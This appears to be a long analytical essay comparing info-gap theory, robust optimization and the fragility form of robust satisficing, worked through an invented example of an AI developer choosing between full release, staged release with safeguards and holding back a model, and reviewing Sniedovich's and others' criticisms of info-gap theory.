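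### Opportuneness

Some errors are favourable, and info-gap theory has a second function for them. The decision maker chooses a windfall threshold, Rw, which is a result better than anyone expects. The opportuneness of an option is the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which that result becomes possible:

opportuneness(q, Rw) = the smallest h for which R(q, u) ≥ Rw for at least one u in U(h)

A small opportuneness value is good because a slight error in the right direction would be enough. Unlike robustness, opportuneness concerns only what an option makes possible, not what it guarantees.

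The release example has allowed no windfalls so far, because it assumed that the tests did not overcount harms. Suppose they might have, and let U(h) run from 1 - h to 1 + h, though never below 0. The robustness values stay the same, because the worst case is still at the upper end. Full release could now yield 90 points if the true harm rate were half the measured rate, so its opportuneness for Rw = 90 is 0.5. Staged release yields at most 70, even if the model does no harm, so its opportuneness for 90 is infinite, the value Ben-Haim assigns when a windfall is impossible.

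With Rc = 40, staged release is more robust and full release is more opportune. Ben-Haim says that most decision makers facing such a conflict choose the more robust option and use opportuneness for fine-tuning. His 2012 paper suggests using opportuneness to break ties between options of similar robustness. He also notes that near the point of greatest robustness, a small change to a design may reduce robustness only slightly while making a windfall much easier to reach.

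Breaking ties by opportuneness can select the option that fails much more severely. At Rc = 60, full and staged release are equally robust, because both fall below 60 once u passes 2. The tie-break would choose full release for its chance of a windfall. But if u turns out to be 5, full release is worth 0 and staged release is worth 45.

### Fragility, which counts the size of a shortfall

Robustness doesn't measure how far an option falls short of Rc, which can matter even when the options are not tied. Suppose Rc is 62. Full release meets it up to u = 1.9 and staged release only up to u = 1.6, so info-gap theory favours full release. At u = 3, however, full release is 22 points short and staged release only 7.

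A newer form of robust satisficing, from operations research, takes the size of a shortfall into account. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, start from a reference distribution, usually the frequencies in past data, and a target that serves as the outcome threshold. The decision maker accepts a target somewhat worse than the best average result in the data, in exchange for a decision that withstands more uncertainty. When the results are costs, the rule is:

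choose an option and a number k ≥ 0 to make k as small as possible, subject to

expected cost under P ≤ target + k × distance from P to the reference distribution, for every distribution P

The distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, as in distributionally robust optimization. If P is the reference distribution, the distance is zero and the option must meet the target. Ramachandra and colleagues therefore require a target no lower than the smallest expected cost that any option achieves on the data. Under any distribution other than the reference distribution, the option may miss the target by at most k times the distance.

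The smallest k that works for an option is its fragility, the largest shortfall from the target per unit of deviation. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Lu and Long, 2026) uses robust satisficing to set prices when a seller is unsure what buyers will pay. It explains that the idea behind the model is to accept a larger shortfall when the true distribution is further from the reference distribution.

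Outcomes in the release example are gains, so a shortfall is the target minus the expected value. Suppose the target is 62, the reference distribution puts all its weight on the estimate u = 1, and, for simplicity, u can't exceed 5.

| True value of u | Distance | Shortfall of A | A, per unit | Shortfall of B | B, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 22 | 11 | 7 | 3.5 |
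| 5 | 4 | 62 | 15.5 | 17 | 4.25 |

An option's fragility is its largest shortfall from the target per unit of error in the estimate of u. It is 15.5 for full release and 4.25 for staged release, so the developer should choose staged release, which has the lower fragility. Holding back is ruled out because its 10 points miss the target even if the estimate is correct. Without an upper limit on u, the fragilities would be 20 for full release and 5 for staged release, the points each loses per unit of u, and the choice would be the same.

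The two forms of robust satisficing agree for most thresholds in this example. Info-gap theory switches from staged to full release at a threshold of 60. The fragility rule switches at 65, above which staged release can't meet the threshold even if the estimate is right. They disagree between 60 and 65, where staged release misses the threshold at smaller errors in the estimate, but less badly.

A target can also come from the data. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, propose this formula:

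target = best average result in the data - χ × s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the results the best-looking option would have had in the data, N is the number of observations, and χ (chi) expresses how cautious the decision maker wants to be. On the invented record of ten earlier releases, full release averages 72 points and staged release 63. With χ = 1, the formula gives a target of about 66.7, which only full release can meet. With χ = 2, the target is about 61.3, which both options meet, and the rule chooses staged release because it is less fragile. The developer no longer has to name an acceptable result, but its choice of χ determines which option is chosen. A target set this way reflects how much of the average might be due to chance in a small sample, so it may not match what the people affected by the release would accept.

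One advantage of robust satisficing over distributionally robust optimization is that the developer doesn't have to choose a radius in advance. According to Sim and colleagues, Long, Sim and Zhou showed that a single value of k gives a guarantee at every distance. For any distance r, the probability that the expected result falls short of the target by more than k × r is at most the probability that the true distribution lies more than r from the data. With a fragility (k) of 5, staged release would miss its target by at most 10 points on average if the true distribution were 2 units from the data. Putting a number on these probabilities still requires past data that resemble the future.

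Whether a developer should tolerate graded failure depends on what happens below the threshold. If 62 points is a business target, 61 is nearly as good, and a rule that counts one as success and the other as failure is too crude. If the threshold marks the point where a beam breaks or a release does irreversible damage, a narrow miss may be as bad as a wide one, and the developer needs to know how much error it would take to reach that point. The fragility rule can also hide rare disasters because it uses expected values, and a small chance of a terrible result may hardly lower the average.

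A developer using info-gap theory can recover some of the missing detail by comparing whole robustness curves instead of robustness at a single threshold. At a threshold of 62 points, full release has a robustness of 0.9 and staged release 0.6. At 45 points, full release has 1.75 and staged release 4. Full release is therefore slightly better at securing the result the developer wants, while staged release is much better at preventing a result far below it. The developer still has to decide which of those matters more. The fragility rule settles this by allowing the same shortfall for each unit of distance. Ramachandra and colleagues also consider a version in which the allowance grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the allowed shortfall.

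## When do the two rules recommend different deployments?

A developer that uses info-gap theory with an outcome threshold of 40 chooses staged release, which has a robustness of 5. Another developer uses robust optimization and sets the horizon of uncertainty at 5. The worst cases are then -20 for full release, 40 for staged release and 10 for holding back, so this developer also chooses staged release. The outcome it can guarantee, 40, is the first developer's threshold.

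The two developers agree because they use the same worst-case curves. Each option's curve shows the lowest value the option could have at each horizon h. The developer using robust optimization fixes h and picks the option whose curve is highest there. The developer using info-gap theory fixes the minimum acceptable outcome and picks the option whose curve stays at or above it out to the largest h. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, points out that the worst-case curve is the inverse of the robustness curve, so swapping the axes turns a plot of one into a plot of the other.

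### Matching a horizon to a threshold

The agreement is general if every option's worst-case curve is continuous and falls strictly as h grows. For any horizon h, the matching threshold is:

Rc = the highest worst-case outcome that any option has at h

To prove this, let q be the option that robust optimization picks at h. Its worst case is exactly Rc at h and lower at any larger horizon, so its robustness is h. Every other option has a worst case of Rc or less at h, and below Rc at any larger horizon. No other option therefore has robustness above h, so q is also the info-gap choice.

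Conversely, let q be the info-gap choice at some threshold Rc, with a finite robustness h. Because q's curve is continuous, its worst case at h is exactly Rc. If another option had a worst case above Rc at h, its curve would still be above Rc slightly beyond h, and that option would be more robust than q. So no option has a better worst case at h, and robust optimization at h also picks q.

Bertsimas and colleagues note a similar swap in classical robust optimization, which can be rewritten as a search for the largest uncertainty set that still allows a given target. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) deals with plans that must satisfy several constraints with a required probability. The planner can fix how far the truth may lie from the data and minimize the risk of breaking a constraint, or fix the risk and maximize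 that distance. Both versions allow the same plans and differ only in how they rank them. Sniedovich argues in *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* that any satisficing problem can be turned into an optimization problem by scoring each option 1 if it meets the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. He concludes that the important choice is which quantities to satisfice and which to optimize.

| Recommendation | Robust optimization, if h is | Info-gap theory, if Rc is |
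|---|---|---|
| A: full release | below 1 | between 60 and 80 |
| B: staged release with safeguards | between 1 and 11 | between 10 and 60 |
| C: holding back | above 11 | 10 or less |

The rules can agree even when their inputs don't match exactly. For example, the threshold that matches h = 3 is 50, but a threshold of 40 also leads to staged release. The rules disagree only when h and Rc fall in different rows of the table.

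### Where the match breaks

Holding back guarantees 10 points at every h, so its curve is flat and the proof doesn't cover it. At h = 11, staged release also guarantees 10 points, so robust optimization ranks the two equally. At the matching threshold of 10, staged release has a robustness of 11 and holding back has unlimited robustness, so info-gap theory favours holding back.

A sudden drop in a curve can have the opposite effect. Suppose a regulator will shut down either release, leaving it worth nothing, if the true harm rate exceeds three times the measured rate. At a threshold of 30, full and staged release then both have a robustness of 2, so robust satisficing ranks them equally. But at h = 2, robust optimization favors staged release, which guarantees 55, over full release, which guarantees 40.

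In both cases, one rule produces a tie and the other a winner. With a single requirement, the two rules never produce different outright winners from a matched pair of inputs, because an option that alone has the best worst case at h is also the only one that meets the matching threshold at h. Two developers might still make different decisions if they break a tie differently. For example, full and staged release tie under both rules at h = 1 and Rc = 60.

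The two rules can choose different deployments when the developer has more than one requirement. Suppose the developer wants an overall value of at least 62 points and no more than 25 points of harm. Full release meets the overall requirement up to h = 0.9 but the harm limit only up to h = 0.25. Staged release meets the overall requirement up to h = 0.6 and the harm limit up to h = 4. An option's robustness is the largest h at which it meets both requirements, which is 0.25 for full release and 0.6 for staged release, so info-gap theory chooses staged release. At h = 0.6, however, the worst-case overall value is 68 for full release and 62 for staged release, so robust optimization applied to overall value chooses full release. The developer can make the rules agree by requiring the harm limit to hold throughout the uncertainty set. This rules out full release, which could cause 32 points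 of harm at h = 0.6.

### When nobody has matched the inputs

One person may choose h and another Rc, or the same person may choose both without comparing them. Suppose a developer believes the true harm rate is at most four times the measured rate, so h = 3. The developer uses robust optimization and chooses staged release, which guarantees 50 points. A colleague who requires only that the outcome not fall below 0 (Rc = 0) uses info-gap theory and holds back, because holding back carries no risk in this example and so always meets that requirement. But if h is 3, every option meets it. The colleague gives up 40 points of worst-case value to guard against errors that the developer considers impossible.

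Ben-Haim is more interested in thresholds that no option can guarantee, a situation he calls very common (Ben-Haim, 2010). With h = 3 and Rc = 62, robust optimization still picks staged release, although it guarantees only 50 points, which is below the threshold. Ben-Haim would pick full release even if he accepted that h was 3, because full release meets the threshold over a wider range of errors.

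That argument is convincing only if every outcome below 62 is equally bad. Otherwise, a robustness of 0.9 rather than 0.6 is a weak reason to choose an option that could be 30 points worse within the horizon of uncertainty Ben-Haim accepts.

Ben-Haim says the rules agree if Rc is below the point where the robustness curves cross, or if the curves never cross. His diagrams compare two options, with an estimated horizon above the crossing. If the only options are full and staged release, and h = 3, the rules agree at any threshold below 60, as he says. If holding back is also an option, they disagree at thresholds of 10 or less.

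In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim gives further reasons for keeping the rules apart. To minimize the worst case, an analyst has to know how wrong the model could be, which isn't needed to calculate robustness. He adds that people usually know least about extreme events, so a plan built around a supposed worst case may be misdirected. Such a plan also ignores whether its guaranteed outcome is good enough. He also argues that the more robust option is sometimes more likely to succeed, but this argument requires assumptions about the unknown probabilities.

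Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as using maximin. An economist who sees a developer choose full release can suppose that the developer believes h is below 1. But the developer can't adopt that belief just because it would make the guaranteed outcome acceptable. Choosing therefore differs from explaining a choice, but this difference protects the decision less than it might seem to, because the developer has more freedom over Rc than over its beliefs.

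### When two robust satisficers disagree

Info-gap theory and the fragility rule can recommend different options at the same threshold. At a threshold of 62, info-gap theory recommends full release, which has a robustness of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for staged release. If u has no upper limit, the fragility rule recommends staged release, which has a fragility of 5, compared with 20 for full release.

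The two measures depend on different parts of the same curves. Robustness depends on where a curve crosses 62, which happens at a small error for both options. Fragility depends on what happens beyond that point. Both options start above 62 and lose value in a straight line, so their shortfall per unit of error keeps growing as the error grows. If H is the largest possible error, and the option falls short of the target there:

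fragility = (target - worst outcome at H) / H

In this example, minimizing fragility therefore means taking the options that meet the target when the estimate is right and choosing the one with the best worst case at H, the largest possible error. Robust optimization at H would choose the same option from that group.

The choice of H can change the recommendation. If u can't exceed 1.95, the fragility is about 1.1 for full release and 1.8 for staged release, so the fragility rule recommends full release, as info-gap theory does. It switches to staged release once u could be more than 2. A developer who adopts the fragility rule to avoid saying how wrong the estimate could be may end up doing so anyway by choosing a range for u.

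Kurtz and van Parys (2026) prove a more general connection in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*. Under certain conditions, at least one decision with the lowest fragility is also the robust optimization choice for some size of uncertainty set. They therefore describe this kind of satisficing as robust optimization "in disguise". One condition is that the decision maker can blend any two options, for example by releasing a model to any fraction of its intended users.

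When there are only a few separate options, robust satisficing can pick one that robust optimization would not pick at any horizon. Suppose adding an extra safeguard to staged release creates a fourth option, worth 63 points at the estimate and losing 4.9 points per unit of h. If u has no upper limit, this option has the lowest fragility at a target of 62, so robust satisficing picks it. Robust optimization never does, because staged release without the extra safeguard has a better worst case at every horizon below 20, and holding back has a better worst case at every horizon above 11.

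Even when a match exists, the obvious pair of inputs may miss it. In their work on pricing, Ma and colleagues prove that for each size of uncertainty set, written r, some revenue target leads both rules to the same selling scheme. In terms of the fragility k, that target is:

matching target = guaranteed revenue + k × r

Under info-gap theory, the matching target would be the guaranteed revenue, but under the fragility rule it is higher by k × r, the shortfall that rule allows at distance r. If the seller sets the target equal to the guaranteed revenue, which the researchers describe as common in practice, the two rules give different schemes.

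In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the target is $0.20 and half the buyers value the product at $0.25. Robust optimization gives those buyers no chance of getting it, while the fragility rule gives them a 30.7 percent chance but lowers the seller's worst-case revenue from $0.20 to $0.12. Ma and colleagues also prove that, for many common reference distributions, buyers at every valuation do better under the fragility rule with this target. The seller's choice of target can therefore matter a good deal to buyers, who have no say in it.

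### Who can defend which input?

Anyone defending a value of h has to explain how far the measured harm rate could be from the true one. Kurtz and van Parys describe a similar problem with modern machine learning predictions, which are often accurate, but the provable limits on their error are so wide that an uncertainty set built from them is practically useless. A developer's harm tests may likewise be roughly right without giving a usable limit on the error.

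Tuning h to get good results doesn't solve this. Kurtz and van Parys tested robust optimization on a problem of choosing among 50 items with uncertain costs. The uncertainty sets that gave the best tradeoffs between average and worst-case cost contained no points from the training data. A developer who chose h this way could justify it by its past performance, but couldn't claim that the truth lies inside the set.

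Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021), in *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, rate the feasibility of specifying worst cases in economic policy as low and that of specifying critical goals as medium, limited mainly by how well policymakers know their own priorities. These ratings are their own judgement, and Ben-Haim invented info-gap theory. They say that engineers can sometimes identify realistic worst cases, but that economic scenarios are usually too complex. Their reasoning is still plausible for AI, because a widely used AI model is more like an economy in this respect than like a metal plate.

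A goal that is easy to state can still be hard to justify. Van den End and Ben-Haim insist that critical goals may be very ambitious. They suggest that policymakers in the 1930s could have aimed to cut unemployment from 25 percent to 15 percent and then to 5 percent within two or three years. An ambitious goal favours full release, so whoever sets the goal also decides how much risk other people bear.

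Ben-Haim says Rc might come from a break-even requirement, a law or the needs of stakeholders. A developer can defend a break-even figure from its accounts, but that figure covers only what the company needs. A regulator with a legal mandate can better defend a limit on harm to others. It may also be able to defend h better than any single developer if it collects many companies' records of how test results compared with later incidents.

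Members of the public can say which harms they would refuse to accept, although they will disagree with each other and can rarely estimate how many harms the tests missed. A separate limit on harm addresses their concerns more directly than a threshold on total points.

When both inputs are defensible, the developer should compare them before relying on either rule. With h = 3 and Rc = 40, only staged release has a robustness of at least 3, so it satisfies both inputs. If Rc is 62 instead, no option satisfies both. The developer then needs better evidence, a safer design or a lower requirement, and choosing between the rules won't provide any of these.

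If nobody can defend either input, Kurtz and van Parys suggest comparing each option's worst case with the best worst case available at each horizon h, and looking for an option that is never far behind. Staged release is at most 15 points behind at every h from 0 to 14. Full release is 150 points behind at h = 11, and holding back is 70 points behind at h = 0. The developer doesn't have to settle on one value of h, but it still needs a rough upper limit. If h could be more than 25, staged release could fall more than 70 points behind, and this rule would recommend holding back.

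## Do the main criticisms of info-gap theory succeed?

The most persistent critic of info-gap theory is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. According to his web page *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, he began campaigning against the theory's spread in Australia at the end of 2006. He argues that info-gap theory is Wald's maximin under another name, and that it examines only values near an estimate that may be badly wrong. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the theory's use in ecology and also questioned how analysts scale the possible errors.

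The dispute has been bitter. Sniedovich's web pages compare the theory to alchemy, and his journal article *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014) calls it "voodoo decision theory". Ben-Haim has called Sniedovich's discussion tendentious. The insults don't affect Sniedovich's mathematics, which readers can check in his published papers. His descriptions of other people's work need more careful checking. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) says that Ben-Haim's two books on the theory never mention worst-case analysis, but *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) quotes a passage about it from the second book.

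### Is info-gap theory a form of maximin?

Ben-Haim's 2006 book calls info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich proves that its robustness calculation is a special case of maximin. His proof treats the option and the horizon as a single joint choice. The decision maker picks an option q together with a horizon h, and Nature then picks any u in U(h). The score is:

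score(q, h, u) = h if R(q, u) ≥ Rc, and minus infinity if R(q, u) < Rc

For any pair of q and h, there are only two possibilities. If q meets the outcome threshold for every u in U(h), the score is h whatever Nature does. If q misses the threshold for even one u in U(h), Nature picks that u and the score is minus infinity. The h with the best worst score is therefore the largest horizon at which q always meets the threshold, which is the definition of q's robustness. Choosing the best q as well gives the most robust option:

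max over q and h of [ min over u in U(h) of score(q, h, u) ] = max over q of robustness(q, Rc)

The left-hand side is Wald's rule applied to this score, which completes the proof.

In the release example with a threshold of 40, suppose the developer picks staged release and h = 5. The worst value Nature can pick is u = 6, where staged release yields exactly 40, so the score is 5. If the developer picks h = 5.1, Nature picks u = 6.1, staged release yields 39.5, and the score is minus infinity. With full release, any h above 2 scores minus infinity. The best pair is therefore staged release and h = 5, the same result as in info-gap theory.

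An option that fails even at the estimate scores minus infinity at every h, whereas Ben-Haim gives it a robustness of zero. Sniedovich's 2007 version of the proof avoids this by multiplying h by 1 if the option meets the threshold and by 0 if it doesn't. The values Nature can choose from also depend on the h that the decision maker picked, unlike in the simplest form of maximin. Sniedovich calls this dependence a technicality. It disappears if Nature can choose any value of u and the score for any u outside U(h) is h, because Nature then gains nothing by choosing such a value.

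In his 2006 book, Ben-Haim argues that maximizing robustness is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis" because the family of sets U(h) has no largest member, so there is usually no worst case. This doesn't answer the theorem, which requires a worst u only within the set U(h) for the chosen h. The definition of robustness already involves that worst case, because it requires the option to succeed for every u in U(h).

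Ben-Haim gives a better reply in his 2012 paper, that the two approaches answer different questions. Worst-case analysis estimates how bad things could get, while info-gap theory estimates how wrong the models could be before the result becomes unacceptable. The theorem is compatible with this because it maximizes a horizon rather than an outcome. A developer can still get different recommendations from info-gap theory and robust optimization, as happened with a threshold of 62 and a horizon of 3.

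Maximin is also a broad category. If only one state is possible, maximin is ordinary maximization, so even expected utility fits the form. Sniedovich's more general theorem, proved in 2011, covers every problem in which an option must satisfy some constraint for all u in a set. Knowing that a rule belongs to such a large family therefore tells us little about whether it makes good choices. Mark Burgman and Helen Regan, who have both used info-gap theory in conservation research, dismissed Sniedovich's criticism as "haggling over terminology". That is partly fair as a response to the maximin theorem.

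The theorem does refute the claim that info-gap theory is radically new. It also means that users can apply robust optimization's methods for handling infinitely many constraints to info-gap problems. But info-gap theory shares a drawback with robust optimization, because a single bad value of u inside the set disqualifies an option, however well it does everywhere else. Sniedovich complains that books on robust optimization often warn about excessive caution while the info-gap literature does not. The release example supports him, since a very low threshold led info-gap theory to recommend holding back.

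### Does the search stop too early?

Sniedovich's second criticism is more damaging. An info-gap calculation starts at the estimate, moves outward and stops at the first failure. But if the uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth, so he sees no reason to examine only the values around it.

He proves that an option's robustness doesn't depend on how wide the total range of possible values is, as long as the range extends slightly past the first failure. With a threshold of 40, staged release has a robustness of 5 whether u could reach 7 or 7,000. Ben-Haim sees this as an advantage, because the developer doesn't have to know how large u could be.

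Info-gap robustness is a version of the radius of stability, which mathematicians have used since about 1960. The radius of stability is how far the settings of a stable system can move from their normal values, in any direction, before the system could become unstable. Info-gap robustness replaces "stable" with "meets the outcome threshold". The measure suits a machine whose settings drift slightly from known values. In *Fooled by local robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) argues that it is unsuitable when the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which are likely.

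Another invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose u could be anything from 1 to 100, and the estimate is 1. Under option D, the developer releases the model but withdraws it if an alarm shows that harm exceeds four times the measured rate. This option fails only if u is between 3 and 4, where the harm is unacceptable but too small to set off the alarm. Option E has no alarm, but its safeguards keep the result acceptable unless u exceeds 5.

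| Option | Fails if u is | Robustness | Acceptable part of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: release with an alarm | between 3 and 4 | 2 | 98 of 99 units |
| E: release without an alarm | above 5 | 4 | 4 of 99 units |

Info-gap theory chooses E, although D gives an acceptable result over almost the whole range. In another of his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich says more generally that the theory's robustness model is not designed to find the decision with the widest range of satisfactory outcomes.

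Whether E is the wrong choice depends on which values of u are likely. E does better than D only if u is between 3 and 4, and D does better only if u is above 5, so choosing E is in effect a bet that u is more likely to be between 3 and 4 than above 5. Believing that small errors are more likely than large ones isn't enough to justify that bet. Suppose the chance of an error falls off exponentially with its size. If u exceeds the estimate by 1 on average, D fails about 9 percent of the time and E about 2 percent. If u exceeds it by 3 on average, D fails about 15 percent of the time and E about 26 percent.

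Counting units isn't neutral either, because it gives every unit of u the same weight. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100, D's lead is much smaller, with D succeeding on 94 percent of the range and E on 35 percent. Sniedovich favours a worst-case analysis of the whole range instead, but that wouldn't necessarily choose D. Both options fail somewhere between 1 and 100, so it would pick whichever fails less badly.

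### When does the estimate matter?

The release example with options A, B and C doesn't have this problem. Full and staged release only get worse as u grows, so once either fails, it fails at every higher value. The outward search therefore finds every value of u at which each option is acceptable. With a threshold of 40, staged release is acceptable wherever full release is, and also when u is between 3 and 6. A different estimate wouldn't change the recommendation. For example, if the developer had started from u = 2, the robustness would be 1 for full release and 4 for staged release.

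D is different because it becomes acceptable again after failing. Before relying on info-gap theory, a developer can look for options like this by checking whether anything in the plan, such as an alarm or a legal limit, takes effect only when things go badly wrong.

With two or more unknowns, the estimate can affect the choice even if no option recovers after failing. In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a value of at least 10 per unit invested. He assumes that errors in the two assets' values are on the same scale. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio has three fifths of the money in the first asset, with a robustness of about 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust portfolio is an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. Sniedovich asks why the investor should prefer the first portfolio to the second if the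 estimates are so doubtful.

In this case the investor would lose little robustness with an even split, which has a robustness of about 7.1 at the first pair of estimates, barely less than the best portfolio. Larger changes in the estimates are more serious. If the estimates are 20 and 10, the most robust portfolio puts all the money in the first asset and has a robustness of 10. If the estimates were reversed, the same portfolio would have a robustness of zero.

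### How do the theory's defenders reply?

Ben-Haim answers that starting from the analyst's models, as every theory of robustness does, doesn't make info-gap theory local. The analyst should have confidence in the decision only near the models if the robustness is small, but over a wide range of errors if it is large. This is a fair description of staged release at a threshold of 40.

But the analyst still has to judge whether a given robustness is large, as Ben-Haim accepts. As a result, Keith Hayes writes in a 2011 report for the Australian Centre of Excellence for Risk Analysis (quoted on Sniedovich's web page about the report), analysts who turn to the theory to avoid specifying probabilities may be disappointed to find that they still have to say which values are plausible. Ben-Haim's reply also doesn't help with D, because the calculation stops at u = 3, before D recovers at u = 4.

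Burgman offers a different defence, which Sniedovich discusses in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (Sniedovich, 2008). Burgman says that someone eventually has to commit to a particular decision, such as buying land for a nature reserve or building a fence, and that it is then useful to know how wrong the estimate could be before the decision became unacceptable. Sniedovich replies that published conservation studies instead use the theory to find the best option under severe uncertainty, and he quotes papers Burgman co-wrote that recommend it for that purpose.

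Sniedovich is right about the papers he quotes, but Burgman's narrower use of the theory is sound. A developer that has already chosen staged release can use the calculation to find the harm rate at which the result stops being acceptable. The answer follows from the formula 70 - 5u and is correct however poor the developer's estimate of the harm rate is. The estimate matters when the developer uses robustness to rank options.

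Sniedovich also argues that when uncertainty is severe, the estimate isn't good enough to justify info-gap theory's search around it. Burgman objected that Sniedovich was defining severe uncertainty too narrowly. Sniedovich answered that he had taken the description from Ben-Haim, who allows the estimate to be a wild guess.

The dilemma works against a theory meant to produce good decisions from a wild guess, but it is less troubling for a developer whose estimate comes from actual tests. Values close to the measured harm rate deserve more attention than values picked at random, even though nobody can defend a probability or a limit for the error. Starting from such an estimate makes sense if the developer also checks what would happen at harm rates further from it.

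Sniedovich and Hayes both recommend repeating the analysis from other estimates as a check. If errors can go in either direction, info-gap theory ranks E over D for every estimate below 4.5 and D over E for every estimate above it. The developer can then ask whether a different but reasonable reading of the tests would put the estimate above 4.5. Hayes gives the case of two equally credible experts who disagree about the best estimate. If their estimates lead to different choices, info-gap theory provides no basis for picking one, because it doesn't include the likelihood of each estimate.

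### How should the errors be scaled?

An analyst who estimates several unknowns has to decide how large the errors in those estimates are relative to each other, as the choice between the misuse and accident safeguards showed. Hayes and colleagues list this decision among their concerns and call it arbitrary.

Suppose a developer is unsure about the harm rate and about how many people will use the model. Plan F remains acceptable if the harm rate is up to 200 percent higher than estimated and the number of users is up to 20 percent higher. For Plan G, the limits are 80 percent for the harm rate and 40 percent for the number of users. A plan's robustness is the largest error in the harm rate at which the plan stays within both limits, given how the two errors are scaled relative to each other.

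| Assumed size of errors in the number of users | Robustness of F | Robustness of G |
|---|---|---|
| Same as errors in the harm rate | 20% | 40% |
| A quarter as large | 80% | 80% |
| A tenth as large | 200% | 80% |

With equal scaling, F reaches its limit on users when both errors are 20 percent, so G is more robust. If errors in the number of users are scaled to be ten times smaller than errors in the harm rate, F can tolerate a 200 percent error in the harm rate and is more robust, even though the plans are the same.

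Even with a single unknown, the analyst's choice of scale can determine which option counts as more robust if the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Suppose one plan needs at least half the expected number of users to cover its costs, and another can handle up to 1.8 times the expected number. Measured in percentages, the second plan is more robust, because it tolerates an error of 80 percent and the first only 50 percent. Measured in factors, the first plan is more robust, because it tolerates an error by a factor of 2 and the second only a factor of 1.8. When a single unknown can be wrong in only one direction, as in the main release example, changing the scale alters the robustness values but never which option fails first.

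This criticism applies to other methods too. In robust optimization, the analyst has to set a range for each quantity, and in distributionally robust optimization, the distance between distributions depends on the units of the data. Info-gap theory is more exposed to the criticism, though, because people often choose it hoping to avoid saying how large the errors are. For some quantities, the relative sizes of the errors are easy to defend. For example, a developer that controls access through a waiting list knows the number of users much better than the harm rate.

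The developer also only needs to know whether errors in the number of users are more or less than a quarter as large as errors in the harm rate. F is more robust if they are less than a quarter as large, and G is more robust if they are more. If the developer can defend one of those claims about the errors, the scaling problem is solved for this choice. Otherwise, it should report that the recommendation depends on the scale.

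### What have other reviewers concluded?

Hayes and colleagues advise ecologists not to use info-gap theory by default when uncertainty is severe. Besides the scaling problem, they criticise its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its focus on the area around that estimate, and the way users bring in plausibility. An analyst may first say that nobody knows how wrong the estimate is, then argue that the robustness covers all plausible errors. In a passage quoted by Sniedovich, Hayes and colleagues say that this contradicts the theory's core premise. They ask future users to explain why the method should give useful answers in their case, instead of just asserting that it deals with severe uncertainty.

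They also found that ecological studies apply the theory almost entirely to uncertain parameters, and usually ignore links between the parameters and errors in the model's structure. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by analysing only u, which can't represent kinds of harm that the tests didn't measure.

Hayes also saw some merit in the theory, and wrote in his 2011 report that its greatest strength is to put uncertainty at the centre of the decision. The theory can also show when the evidence is too weak to support a choice. If the ranking of two options reverses at a low robustness, a small error is enough to make either unacceptable. For example, the curves for full and staged release cross at about 60 points. A developer that needs about that many points should gather more evidence before choosing either option if it thinks the true harm rate could easily be more than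 twice the measured rate.

The philosopher Jan Sprenger is more favourable to info-gap theory. In *Environmental Risk Analysis* (2012), he agrees that it measures local robustness and says it is clearly inadequate if the estimate is grossly mistaken. But he thinks it improves on naive expected utility maximization because it includes uncertainty about the inputs. His evidence is a single conservation case, which other researchers reanalysed after the original decision had turned out badly, so it gives limited support to the claim that info-gap theory leads to better decisions in general.

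Neither review is fully independent of the dispute. Both rely on Sniedovich's work for the locality argument, although Sprenger also thanks Burgman and Regan for their comments. This lack of independence matters less than it would in reports of experiments, because anyone can check that argument with a few lines of arithmetic.

Sprenger also suggests a way to deal with errors in the structure of a model. He distinguishes a decision that remains best when the assumptions of one model change from a conclusion that several quite different models support. The first kind of robustness is useful when there is one reasonable model with uncertain parameters, and the second is useful when several models compete. Sprenger was writing about environmental policy, but a developer could likewise analyse a release under separate models of how harm arises. One model might assume that the tests undercounted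 known harms, and another that users find a kind of misuse that nobody tested for. If staged release is acceptable under both, the developer has a stronger reason to choose it than if it were only highly robust under the first.

The criticism about locality doesn't apply to every form of robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad set info-gap theory aside and study the rule as used in Robust Decision Making, a RAND method that simulates many futures to find where each policy fails. A simulation that covered the whole range from 1 to 100 would show that D recovers, although the analysts would still have to choose which futures to include and how to weight them. The fragility rule also covers what happens beyond the first failure, because it limits the shortfall at every distance from the reference distribution. It still needs a scale for measuring that distance, so the scaling problem remains.

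## Can robust satisficing be justified without probabilities?

Choosing between the release with an alarm and the one without amounted to a bet on which errors were more likely. If robust satisficing always involves such a bet, people who can't defend any probabilities have no special reason to use it. Schwartz and colleagues deny that it does, and argue that robust satisficing is the right standard for anyone whose evidence doesn't support probabilities. Their example is a student choosing a college.

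### The college choice

The standard method is to list everything that matters in a large spreadsheet, such as location, social life and the field biology programme, and give each item a weight. The student then scores every college on each item and picks the one with the highest weighted total. Schwartz and colleagues point out that much of this is guesswork. The scores may be wrong, a seventeen-year-old may later care about other things, and nobody can predict whether the best biology professor will leave. Attaching a probability to each number only adds more guesses.

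Schwartz and colleagues suggest asking instead which college would still be satisfactory if the guesses were wrong. In their example, Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one. Brown also has excellent programmes in music and molecular biology. Brown could therefore lose more professors than Swarthmore, and the student's interests could change more there, before the student became dissatisfied. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that Brown is more robust and that the comparison used no judgement of probability.

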